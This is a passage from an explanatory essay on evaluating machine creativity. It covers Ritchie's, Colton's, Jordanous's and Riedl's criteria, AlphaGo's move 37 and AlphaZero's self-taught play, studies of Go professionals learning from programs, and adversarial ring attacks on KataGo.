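- good new outputs as a share of all outputs: |{x ∈ O − I : val(x) ≥ γ}| / |O|
- good, untypical outputs as a share of the new ones: |{x ∈ O − I : val(x) ≥ γ and typ(x) ≤ β}| / |O − I|

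A program meets a criterion if the ratio exceeds a further threshold, θ. The last of these ratios comes closest to what people usually mean by "creative" because it combines quality with both kinds of novelty.

### Ten melodies

Suppose that a program generates ten melodies and that judges give them these ratings. All the numbers are invented.

| Melody | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
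| Typicality | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Value | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The evaluator counts a melody as untypical if its typicality is 0.5 or less, and judges a program creative if the third ratio is above 0.25. At first, none of the ten melodies appears to be in the inspiring set. If a melody needs a value of at least 0.6 to count as good, melodies 7, 8 and 9 are both good and untypical, so the ratio is 3/10 and the program passes. If it needs at least 0.75, only melody 7 qualifies, so the ratio is 1/10 and the program fails.

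Then somebody finds melodies 1, 2, 3 and 7 in the collection of songs that the programmer used. Six new melodies remain, and the ratios become:

| Ratio | γ = 0.6, no copies | γ = 0.75, no copies | γ = 0.6, four copies | γ = 0.75, four copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good / all | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Good and new / all | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Good, untypical and new / new | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

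With the higher bar, the program now has no good melodies of its own, because all four of its best were copies. With the lower bar, the share of good new melodies halves, as expected, but the third ratio rises from 3/10 to 2/6, because finding the copies removed one good, untypical melody from the numerator and four melodies from the denominator. A program that copied 99 melodies and wrote one good, untypical melody would score a perfect 1. An evaluator therefore has to read this ratio together with the share of outputs that are not copies, which is another of Ritchie's criteria and is 0.6 here.

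A melody that differs from a known song by one note would still count as new. Ritchie acknowledges this weakness and suggests treating anything within a certain distance of the inspiring set as known, but somebody then has to decide how to measure the distance between two melodies. For a large language model, even listing the inspiring set would be hard.

In real evaluations, too, the results depend heavily on the chosen thresholds. Ritchie describes how Pablo Gervás applied the criteria to WASP, a program that had written 168 short stanzas modelled on a sixteenth-century Spanish sonnet. With the quality threshold at 0.7, 24% of the stanzas counted as good, and at 0.3, 68% did. With the quality and typicality thresholds both at 0.7, 5% counted as good and untypical. That share was 21% when Gervás lowered only the quality threshold to 0.3, and zero when he set both thresholds at 0.5.

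In another study, Haenen and Rauchas had judges rate 21 generated melodies. One of their thresholds for quality was the average rating the judges gave to melodies by people, and eight of the 21 passed it. This threshold is better than a round number because it at least ties "good" to something outside the program. But Haenen and Rauchas concluded that their program could produce creative melodies because the judges rated a single melody as untypical but good. This is weak evidence, since one such rating among 21 melodies on a subjective scale could easily be noise.

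Some evaluators have also changed what the ratings mean. For Divago, a program that blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird", evaluators measured value by how well each result met the goal that already guided the program's search. Divago's perfect average for value on one set of tasks therefore showed only that the search had worked.

Ritchie recommends choosing the relevant criteria and reporting the ratios as a profile of the program's behaviour, without a pass mark. He did not intend them as a checklist, and no program could do well on all of them at once, because some measure how typical its output is and others how atypical.

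### Skill, appreciation and imagination

Ritchie deliberately ignores how a program works. He argues that people normally judge each other's creativity by what they make, and that researchers who build a favourite mechanism into the definition of creativity can no longer test which mechanisms lead to it.

Colton (2008), in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, argues that an assessment of art can properly consider how the artist made it. He describes an art lover who sees two paintings of apparently random dots. One artist explains that each dot is a friend, its colour shows how the artist feels about them, and its position shows how close they are. The other artist just dabbed on random colours. The art lover wants to buy the painting of the friends but comes back when both artists are away, cannot tell which painting is which, and buys neither. Colton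 thinks it perfectly reasonable to prefer one of the paintings even though they look so alike.

Simon Colton proposes that people should call a program creative only if they perceive its behaviour as skilful, appreciative and imaginative. A painter without skill would produce nothing, one without appreciation would produce nothing of value, and one without imagination would produce only pastiche. He calls these qualities the legs of a "creative tripod", which falls over if any of them is missing. The programmer and the audience may contribute to each quality, but the program must show all three itself.

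AARON, which Boden used as an example of machine creativity, fails this criterion. Colton grants that it is skilful and imaginative, but it cannot judge the value of its own pictures, and Harold Cohen chose which ones to keep. The art program NEvAr passes when it runs automatically, because it rates its own images. Colton's mathematical program, HR, also passes. He gave it only the ability to multiply two numbers, and within ten minutes it had conjectured that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. (A number is refactorable if it is divisible by the number of its divisors. Nine, for instance, has three divisors and is divisible by three.) The proof is short, since every divisor of an odd number is odd and only perfect squares have an odd number of divisors, but Colton believed that nobody had made the conjecture before. He was stricter with his painting program, The Painting Fool,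 which had not yet shown all three qualities at the same time.

Colton's tripod is easy to apply, mostly because it leaves so much unspecified. He counts software as appreciative if it can detect the important parts of a photograph. By that modest standard, an AI agent that criticises and revises its own drafts would probably pass. Jordanous points out that Colton does not say who should decide whether a program has the required qualities, and that he judged his own systems in his examples.

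Seeming creative is also different from being creative. Colton wrote The Painting Fool's website in the program's voice, and reports anecdotally that people valued its pictures more when they could watch it add each stroke. This is useful evidence about audiences, but showing the strokes does not make a program more imaginative.

### Stating the definition first

Jordanous does not offer another fixed definition. Her procedure, SPECS, has three steps:

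1. State what it means to be creative, first in general and then in the program's own domain.
2. Turn the definition into separate standards.
3. Test the program against each standard and report the results.

An evaluator may use any definition of creativity, including the tripod or Ritchie's criteria, but has to state it and justify the choice. Jordanous recommends a definition with 14 components. She found them by identifying 694 words that appear unusually often in academic writing on creativity and grouping them by meaning. The components include originality, value, competence in the domain, dealing with uncertainty, independence, and intention and emotional involvement.

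She tried the procedure on four programs that improvise music. She asked 34 people, most of them musicians, what creativity in improvisation meant to them, and weighted each component by its share of their comments. Social interaction and communication had the largest share at 14.9%, followed by intention and emotional involvement at 13.9% and domain competence at 12.5%. Originality received 5.8% and value 5.1%, so the two parts of the standard definition made up about a ninth of the total. These weights are rough, since people may mention something often without thinking it matters most. Still, they suggest that musicians mean much more than "original and effective" when they talk about creative improvising.

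Six expert judges then rated two programs each, so each program had three judges. GenJam, which plays jazz with a human partner, came first with a weighted average of 5.0 out of a possible 7.1 or so. Voyager scored 3.3, Impro-Visor 2.5 and GAmprovising 2.4. Jordanous also evaluated the same programs using the tripod, Ritchie's criteria and a survey of 111 people. GenJam came first and GAmprovising last under most of the methods, but the order of the other two varied. Several survey respondents said they wanted a definition of creativity before they rated anything.

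Jordanous regards the totals as less useful than the judges' comments on each component, which programmers can use to decide what to improve. The totals also mix factual and philosophical questions. The judges thought GenJam's emotional involvement came from the human player. Someone who is sure machines have no feelings or intentions could therefore deduct up to 13.9% of the possible score without listening to the music.

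The requirement to state a definition first is probably the most valuable part of SPECS. Lamb (2018) surveyed the field and found many proposed methods of questionable reliability and validity, and many with little basis in the psychology or philosophy of human creativity. An evaluator using SPECS can still choose a poor or convenient definition, but other people can see it and will notice if the evaluator later replaces it.

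### Harder and harder requests

The 2001 Lovelace Test depended on whether designers could explain an output. In Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test, a human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a picture, and a set of constraints in ordinary language. A referee rules out requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The machine passes a round if the evaluator is satisfied that its artefact is of the right type and meets all the constraints. The evaluator keeps adding constraints until the machine fails. The machine's score is the number of rounds it passes, averaged over several evaluators.

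An evaluator might first ask for a story about a lost key, then require that a dog tell it, and then that the dog misunderstand what keys are for. A program that can only retrieve stories will soon fail, because nobody has written one that fits an arbitrary list of demands. The test is therefore a fairly good check on combinational creativity and on the cruder charges of copying. It also produces a number without requiring a definition of creativity.

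But a story can meet every constraint and still be dull, since the test requires neither surprise nor quality. A machine that ignored a constraint because it had thought of a better story would fail. The evaluator may also supply much of the creativity, because inventing a dog who misunderstands keys is a large part of writing the story. Franceschelli and Musolesi report a strong correlation between how creative a prompt is and how creative a language model's output is. Finally, the referee rejects requests that an average person could not be expected to meet, so the test cannot separate a competent writer from a great one.

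### What AI agents are said to lack

Franceschelli and Musolesi grant AI agents functionalist creativity but not transformational creativity, partly because they think agents only interpolate and extrapolate from their training examples. If the examples are points along a line, interpolation fills a gap between two points, and extrapolation continues the line past the last one. Hyperpolation leaves the line in a direction that none of the examples contained. Transforming a domain requires hyperpolation because it means changing or dropping one of the dimensions that define the domain.

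Their other reason concerns kinds of inference. Deduction derives conclusions from given premises, and induction generalises from cases. Abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain the evidence, and in its creative form it invents a new law to do so. Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that language models can prove new theorems from established premises but cannot form original premises from experience. They discuss a result in theoretical physics for which GPT-5.2 simplified a series of expressions, found a pattern and proposed a general formula, and they class this as closer to induction and extrapolation. That seems fair if the formula only continues a visible pattern, but the line between induction and abduction is blurry, since someone who finds a law behind a set of data has also found a pattern in it.

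Franceschelli and Musolesi also rely on their premise that a language model's output stays within what people have already laid out. In Wiggins's framework, the universe of possible texts is far larger than the set that fits current conventions. A language model gives some probability to every next token, so unless the program discards unlikely tokens, it could in principle write any text short enough for it to handle, including one that founds a new geometry. The premise may therefore show that a transformational text is improbable, but not that it is impossible. How improbable it is depends on what the model has learned, and human writing includes many accounts of people changing the rules of their fields.

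Franceschelli and Musolesi would accept a new artistic style, geometry or programming paradigm as a counterexample, or any other result that changes a paradigm. A proof of an old conjecture from accepted axioms would not qualify by itself. These counterexamples are vague because Franceschelli and Musolesi don't explain how to tell a new style from a striking variation on an old one. It may also take decades for people to agree that a paradigm has changed.

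Ontological creativity, the other half of their framework, depends on the process and the creator. Here Franceschelli and Musolesi credit agents with two advances over plain language models, since agents can evaluate their own drafts before returning one and can respond to their surroundings and to other agents. They say that agents still lack three things:

- Intrinsic motivation. Agents work on tasks that others give them, and do not choose a problem because it interests them. Rewarding a program for exploring is only an "approximate, synthetic" version.
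- Continual learning. An agent can save notes and read them later, but the same unchanged model reads them, so its past work does not shape it as a person's does.
- Intentionality and personality. An agent follows a programmed routine and cannot refuse to generate a response. (A chatbot can decline a request, but declining is also a response.)

Of these, continual learning is the easiest to check, because engineers can see whether an agent's experience changes the model itself. Motivation is harder to check, because critics could call an agent's interest synthetic even if it started choosing its own problems. Franceschelli and Musolesi tie intentionality to consciousness, so on their view behaviour alone could not establish it. A machine could therefore meet part of the ontological criterion through its behaviour, but the rest depends on whether machines feel anything, which Jefferson doubted.

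### The criteria compared

An evaluator who sets a criterion before seeing what a system can do cannot tailor it to include or exclude that system. Most of these criteria are older than today's language models, but evaluators still make some of the important choices after seeing what a system can do.

| Criterion | Product or process? | Set before the systems it is applied to? | Pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
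| Wiggins's framework | Mainly process | Yes for current models, but an analyst must still write down each domain's rules | No |
| Ritchie's criteria | Product | The formulas, yes for current models; the thresholds, often not | Only if the evaluator sets θ |
| Colton's tripod | Mainly process, as people perceive it | No for AARON and HR; yes for current models | All three qualities, with no minimum level for each |
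| Jordanous's SPECS | Depends on the definition; both in the music study | The evaluator states the standards before testing, but may already know the system | No |
| Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 | Product | The procedure, yes for current models; evaluators choose the constraints during the test | No, a count of rounds |
| Franceschelli and Musolesi, functionalist | Mainly product | No for the agents of early 2026; yes for later ones | No, only examples of what would count as transformational |
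| Franceschelli and Musolesi, ontological | Process and creator | No for the agents of early 2026; yes for later ones | No, but they name three missing traits |

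## Chess and Go: what the game records show

Game records are good evidence about machine creativity because every move is public and dated, and the rules, not a judge's taste, determine who won. Anyone can check whether people had played a move before. But the result reflects the whole game, and a player can win despite a poor idea or lose after a brilliant one. Rating a single move therefore takes the opinion of a stronger player. The strongest players in both chess and Go are now programs, so machines often supply the ratings too.

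### Deep Blue and brute force

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that Deep Blue worked much like the strong chess programs of the next two decades. Such a program scores a position with a weighted sum of features that people have chosen, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. It looks ahead through an enormous number of continuations, assuming that each side will choose its best move, and skips lines that cannot change the decision. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second.

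Many people credited Deep Blue's win to brute force. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) adds that Deep Blue also relied on the specialised knowledge of chess grandmasters. This reliance weakens the case for Deep Blue's creativity more than brute force does, because if grandmasters decided what makes a position good, they deserve some of the credit for a good move. Fast calculation does not stop a move from being new, and Turing had already argued that working out consequences can be a real achievement.

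In *Machine creativity*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2016) reports that Shay Bushinsky, who co-wrote the program Junior, argued in 2009 that computers were more creative than people at chess. Silver disagreed because he thought that breaking a rule is creative only if one knows the rule. A chess program might play a move that no person would consider, but it does not know that the move is unusual. He made an exception for AlphaGo.

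### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves. For Go the figures are about 250 and 150, so looking ahead as Deep Blue did is hopeless, and nobody had managed to write a good formula for scoring a Go position. AlphaGo learned to do both jobs, choosing which moves to examine and scoring positions. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui. The one that played Lee Sedol used a similar approach. DeepMind trained it in three stages:

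1. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players. It named the right move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen, against 44.4% for the best earlier program.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. Training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The copy then beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. A value network learned to predict the winner from a position, using 30 million positions from as many self-play games.

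In the last stage, the engineers checked the value network for memorisation. When they first trained it on complete human games, its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on others, so it had largely memorised the results. They then trained it on one position from each self-play game, and the errors were 0.226 and 0.234, which means what it had learned carried over to new positions.

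During a game, AlphaGo runs many simulations of how play might continue. At each position *s* in a simulation, it follows the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) = k × P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move. P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gives it. N is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, and k is a factor that is the same for every move in the position and grows as the search continues. The bonus u therefore favours moves that a strong human would probably play, but it shrinks with each simulation that goes through them.

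When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. It then updates the average score (Q) and visit count (N) of every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

In this example with invented numbers, a conventional move has a prior of 0.4 and an odd one has a prior of 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. Results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and an untried move starts at 0. The conventional move turns out to be worth 0.05 and the odd one 0.20. The example omits the other legal moves.

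| Point in the search | k | Conventional move: Q + u | Odd move: Q + u | Search tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional move tried 99 times, odd move never | 50 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 | 0 + 0.005 = 0.005 | Conventional |
| Conventional move tried 39,999 times, odd move never | 1,000 | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 | Odd |
| Odd move tried once | 1,000 | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | Odd |
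| Odd move tried 999 times | about 1,000 | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0.20 + 0.0001 = 0.20 | Odd |

After roughly 40,000 more simulations, the search has tried the odd move more often than the conventional one, so AlphaGo plays it. If the first simulation had scored the odd move at −0.10 instead, its total would have been −0.05 and the search would have gone back to the conventional move, as happens with most odd moves. The rule doesn't reward a move for being unusual. A low prior only delays the search in trying a move, and after that the choice depends on the simulation results.

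### Move 37 and move 78

On move 37 of its second game against Lee, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players had a proverb that recommended the third line for taking territory and the fourth for influence. Michael Redmond, a top professional who was commentating, said the move was "very different from anything I had seen before". David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, later found that the policy network had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it.

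That is about a thirtieth of the chance that someone choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have picked the move. But many of the other empty points were bad places to play and probably had tiny priors too. A low prior shows that a move is unexpected, but telling an inspired move from a silly one requires an estimate of the move's value. AlphaGo's search supplied such an estimate, and AlphaGo won the game. Mihai, in *Beyond the AI paradox*, says that professionals first mocked the move and came to admire it as they analysed it. Their analysis is stronger evidence than the win, since AlphaGo might also have won with a conventional move.

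Albert Silver thinks the prior also answers his objection about intent. AlphaGo had a model of what people would do and deliberately departed from it, so in his view it knew the rule it was breaking. He is partly right, since the policy network does represent the conventions of human play, at least statistically. But the low prior counted against move 37, so the search did not choose the move because it was unconventional. His test also gives an odd result for later programs that learned without human games. They have no model of human convention to depart from, so they would count as less creative than AlphaGo even when they play stranger and better moves.

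Lee lost the match 4–1, according to a University of Alberta chronology. His one win came in game four, where on move 78 he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move but that its own estimate did not reflect this until around move 87. DeepMind reportedly found that the policy network had also given Lee's move a probability of about one in ten thousand.

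The selection rule suggests how this could happen. AlphaGo uses the same rule to simulate its opponent's replies, so it runs few simulations of a reply to which the policy network assigns a very low probability. If those few look bad for the opponent, the search turns to other replies. The policy network assigned similarly low probabilities to the two famous moves of the match, one played by AlphaGo and the other by its human opponent.

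### Learning without human games

AlphaGo first learned from human moves, so a critic could say that its originality was a variation on what people had taught it. That objection doesn't apply to DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules but no human games, as they report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

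A single network outputs both move probabilities, **p**, and an estimate of the winner, v. A tree search guided by this network usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term is small when the network predicts the actual winner, z. The second is small when its move probabilities match those from the search, π. The last term keeps the settings from growing too large. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better move probabilities to train on.

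After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat it after less than a day of training. During training, AlphaGo Zero found several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals study, but it eventually chose previously unknown variations more often.

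AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls it the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues describe this selective search as arguably more "human-like". Training still took a lot of computing power, as DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. During training, AlphaZero also independently discovered the 12 openings that people play most often. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that the program's internal representations corresponded closely to many human chess concepts, although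 it had never seen a human game.

These results refute the charge of copying for Go and chess. In Ritchie's terms, the inspiring set contained no games. AlphaZero did not copy the well-known openings it played, so they were psychologically new even though people had found them first. The previously unknown joseki were also historically new. People supplied the rules, the aim of winning and the learning method, but none of these contains a joseki. The argument does not apply to language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

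### What people learned from the programs

Lee said that AlphaGo "made me question human creativity". Other professionals started to study with Go programs, and their later games are one way to test whether the machines' ideas were useful to people.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo, a strong open-source program, choose a move in each position and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. The human move's score is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human move scores 97.

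A game counted as more novel the sooner its sequence of moves differed from that of every earlier game in the database.

Quality had hardly changed in 66 years, and it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Novel moves also began to come earlier, although the growing stock of old games should have pushed them later. The regression coefficients imply the following average differences in quality, in percentage points, after adjusting for the player and the move number:

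| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6. Before the programs, professionals' novel moves were on average 0.6 points worse than their other moves, and afterwards they were still about 0.1 points worse.

Memorising the programs' moves may explain part of the players' improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Shin and colleagues found that quality still rose when they excluded the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also rose in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has left known sequences, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The rise in novelty remained when they added to the database 600,000 computer-generated moves dated just before the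 change.

The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw a program, so it cannot prove that AI caused the change, though the timing makes other explanations less likely. It also rates moves with KataGo, which is itself a Go program, so players who adopt the style of Go programs may score well partly because they play like KataGo. And a sequence of moves that is new to the database need not contain a new idea, since a trivial change in the order of moves is enough to produce one.

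A smaller study tried to teach a program's ideas directly. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not. They represented a concept as a direction, **v**, in the space of the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with ones that it had considered and rejected. They then searched for the simplest direction that satisfied

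**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at each step, where **z**⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and **z**⁻ its activity along a rejected one. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero to solve new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped another 27.1% of the remainder because the concepts were not more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

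One surviving concept involves a bishop that a grandmaster moved to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and still come out better. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them here. In Boden's terms, this looks at least as combinational as exploratory.

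Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on such concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters got 13 of 52 puzzles right before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and did worse on two. This is encouraging, but four people is a very small sample, and nobody studied an unrelated set of solutions for comparison. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero and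 only indirectly measure improvement at chess.

### Halina on insight

Halina accepts that AlphaGo's play meets Boden's three criteria. She then asks whether AlphaGo solves problems with what animal psychologists call insight. In one experiment, food hangs from a perch on a long string. Some ravens reach the food on their first attempt by repeatedly pulling up a length of string and stepping on it to hold it. Psychologists who call this insight usually credit the bird with simulating actions before it performs them and with understanding general properties of objects that apply well beyond this task.

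Halina argues that AlphaGo has the first ability. Its tree search tries out moves it may never play, including moves that have never earned it a reward, and rejects those that turn out badly. Even if running tens of thousands of simulations counts as trial and error on a large scale, the errors happen inside the simulation. Simulation is useful to animals for the same reason, because it helps them avoid errors in the real world.

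AlphaGo lacks the second ability. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points gets extra points. A person can adapt to this rule after hearing one sentence, but AlphaGo could not play the variant successfully. AlphaZero is general only in the sense that engineers can train it afresh for each game, and what it learns about shogi does not help it with Go.

This account of what AlphaGo can and cannot do is convincing, but it does not show that AlphaGo's moves are less creative. Boden's criteria do not require an idea to be useful in other domains, and few people would call a composer uncreative for being bad at chess. Halina similarly concludes that AlphaGo is creative, though by a different process from the one found in animals and without domain-general understanding.

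### Exploratory or transformational?

Halina also thinks there is a compelling case for calling AlphaGo transformationally creative. Boden defines a conceptual space partly by what a social group knows and values, and AlphaGo radically changed how Go players think. Besides move 37, AlphaGo left joseki before professionals considered them finished, and it crawled repeatedly along the second line, which a proverb calls "the route to defeat".

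Some people argue that move 37 was only exploratory because they take the space to be the rules of Go, under which the move was always legal. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher whom Mihai quotes, says that programs find new moves in games because a game is "a very closed system and a simple system". He thinks a computer searching such a space may find something people have missed, but he does not expect the same in art, where the space is open-ended.

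On Wiggins's framework, whether AlphaGo's play was transformational depends on whether the space is the rules of Go or the conventions of expert play, so both sides can be right. The standard for a good move was still whether it helps to win. That alone is not a reason to reject AlphaGo's play as transformational for anyone who accepts Kekulé's benzene ring as an example, because the ring did not change the standard for a good theory either.

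A better objection is that people, not AlphaGo, transformed the conventions of Go. AlphaGo did not set out to revise them, and professionals had to work out what its moves implied. A fossil can also overturn a theory without being creative. Unlike a fossil, though, AlphaGo found its moves by comparing them with the conventional ones and estimating that they were better. It is probably most accurate to say that AlphaGo explored what the rules allow and that people transformed their own conventions in response. The main evidence for the transformation is the change in professional play after 2016, and move 37 alone would not have been enough.

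The evidence from chess and Go does not refute Efros's doubt about art. Programs could play millions of games against themselves because the rules score each one automatically. Game records cannot show what a program would do where no such score exists.

### Losing to odd strategies

Superhuman Go programs also have weaknesses that a good human player would not have. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary specifically to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

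The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often drops only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start.

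Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training games. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which ran 65,536 simulations per move.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo learned to defend. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, then won 81% of games at a lower but still superhuman setting.
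- They trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network. It lost to ring attacks too.

Most of the reliable new attacks used a ring of a slightly different size or shape. People find these differences subtle and the defence about equally easy each time, but what KataGo learned about one ring did not carry over well to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistake. Self-taught programs have struggled with other simple patterns. AlphaGo Zero was late to learn ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners learn early, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that another strong program, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled them.

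Halina had held that AlphaGo's understanding did not extend beyond standard Go. The ring attacks show that programs of this type also have gaps in their understanding of standard Go itself. A person who understands why surrounded stones die can apply the idea to a ring without having seen one. KataGo seems to have learned something that gives the right answer in nearly all the positions that arise in self-play but a badly wrong one in these ring positions. This is good evidence that it does not understand capture as people do.

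Failure against a ring attack is much weaker evidence that the programs are not creative. Professionals had blind spots too, such as their distrust of the second line, and nobody concluded from this that they had never had a creative idea. The failure also does not make AlphaGo Zero's new joseki any less new or effective in ordinary games.

The adversary is a harder case for the product view. Its strategy surprised experts and beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go players in the world. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although many players had used KataGo since 2019. The strategy therefore seems to meet Boden's three criteria, provided that "valuable" can mean valuable against one type of opponent, since it is worthless as a general way to play Go.

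## Controlled comparisons of people and language models

No rules determine which of two poems is better in the way that the rules of Go determine who wins, so researchers need another way to compare people with language models at writing or having ideas. Some give models the tests that psychologists have used for decades to score creativity in people. Others ask readers or experts to judge finished poems, stories and research proposals without telling them whether a person or a model wrote them.

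### The laboratory tests

Most of the tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, which dates from 1960, people list uses for a common object such as a brick. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives building a house as a typical answer and weighing down paper as a more creative one. People usually rate the answers for originality, though software increasingly does.

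The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, named after the psychologist E. Paul Torrance, include verbal and drawing tasks. They give scores for fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (the number of categories the ideas fall into), originality and elaboration (the amount of detail).

The Divergent Association Task is much shorter. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a computer scores the list. The computer represents each word as a vector, a long row of numbers learned from which words tend to occur together in a huge collection of text. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. The semantic distance between words with vectors **v** and **w** is

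d(**v**, **w**) = 100 × (1 − **v** · **w** / (‖**v**‖ ‖**w**‖)).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Zhuo and colleagues say that "rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer". Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had three, with "shoes" as (1, 2, 2) and "soccer" as (2, −1, 2). Each vector has length 3, and multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 2 − 2 + 4 = 4. The cosine is 4/(3 × 3), or 0.44, so the distance is 56. If "rosemary" was (2, 2, 1) and "prickle" was (2, −2, 1), the cosine would be 1/9 and the distance 89. The score for a list is the average distance over all pairs of words. The usual procedure scores only the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs, so that a spelling mistake or two doesn't spoil the score.

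This formula doesn't measure whether an idea is any good, so the task covers at most the "original" half of the standard definition. It may also reward lists that involve no creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compares language models with two deliberately uncreative programs, one that draws random words from a dictionary database and one that picks words based on how the task is scored.

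Expert rating avoids this problem. Several experts in a field rate each work independently, and the researchers check how closely the ratings agree. Experts can judge value as well as novelty, in anything from a haiku to a research plan. But their time is expensive, so the samples are often small.

### Why a valid test for people may not be valid for models

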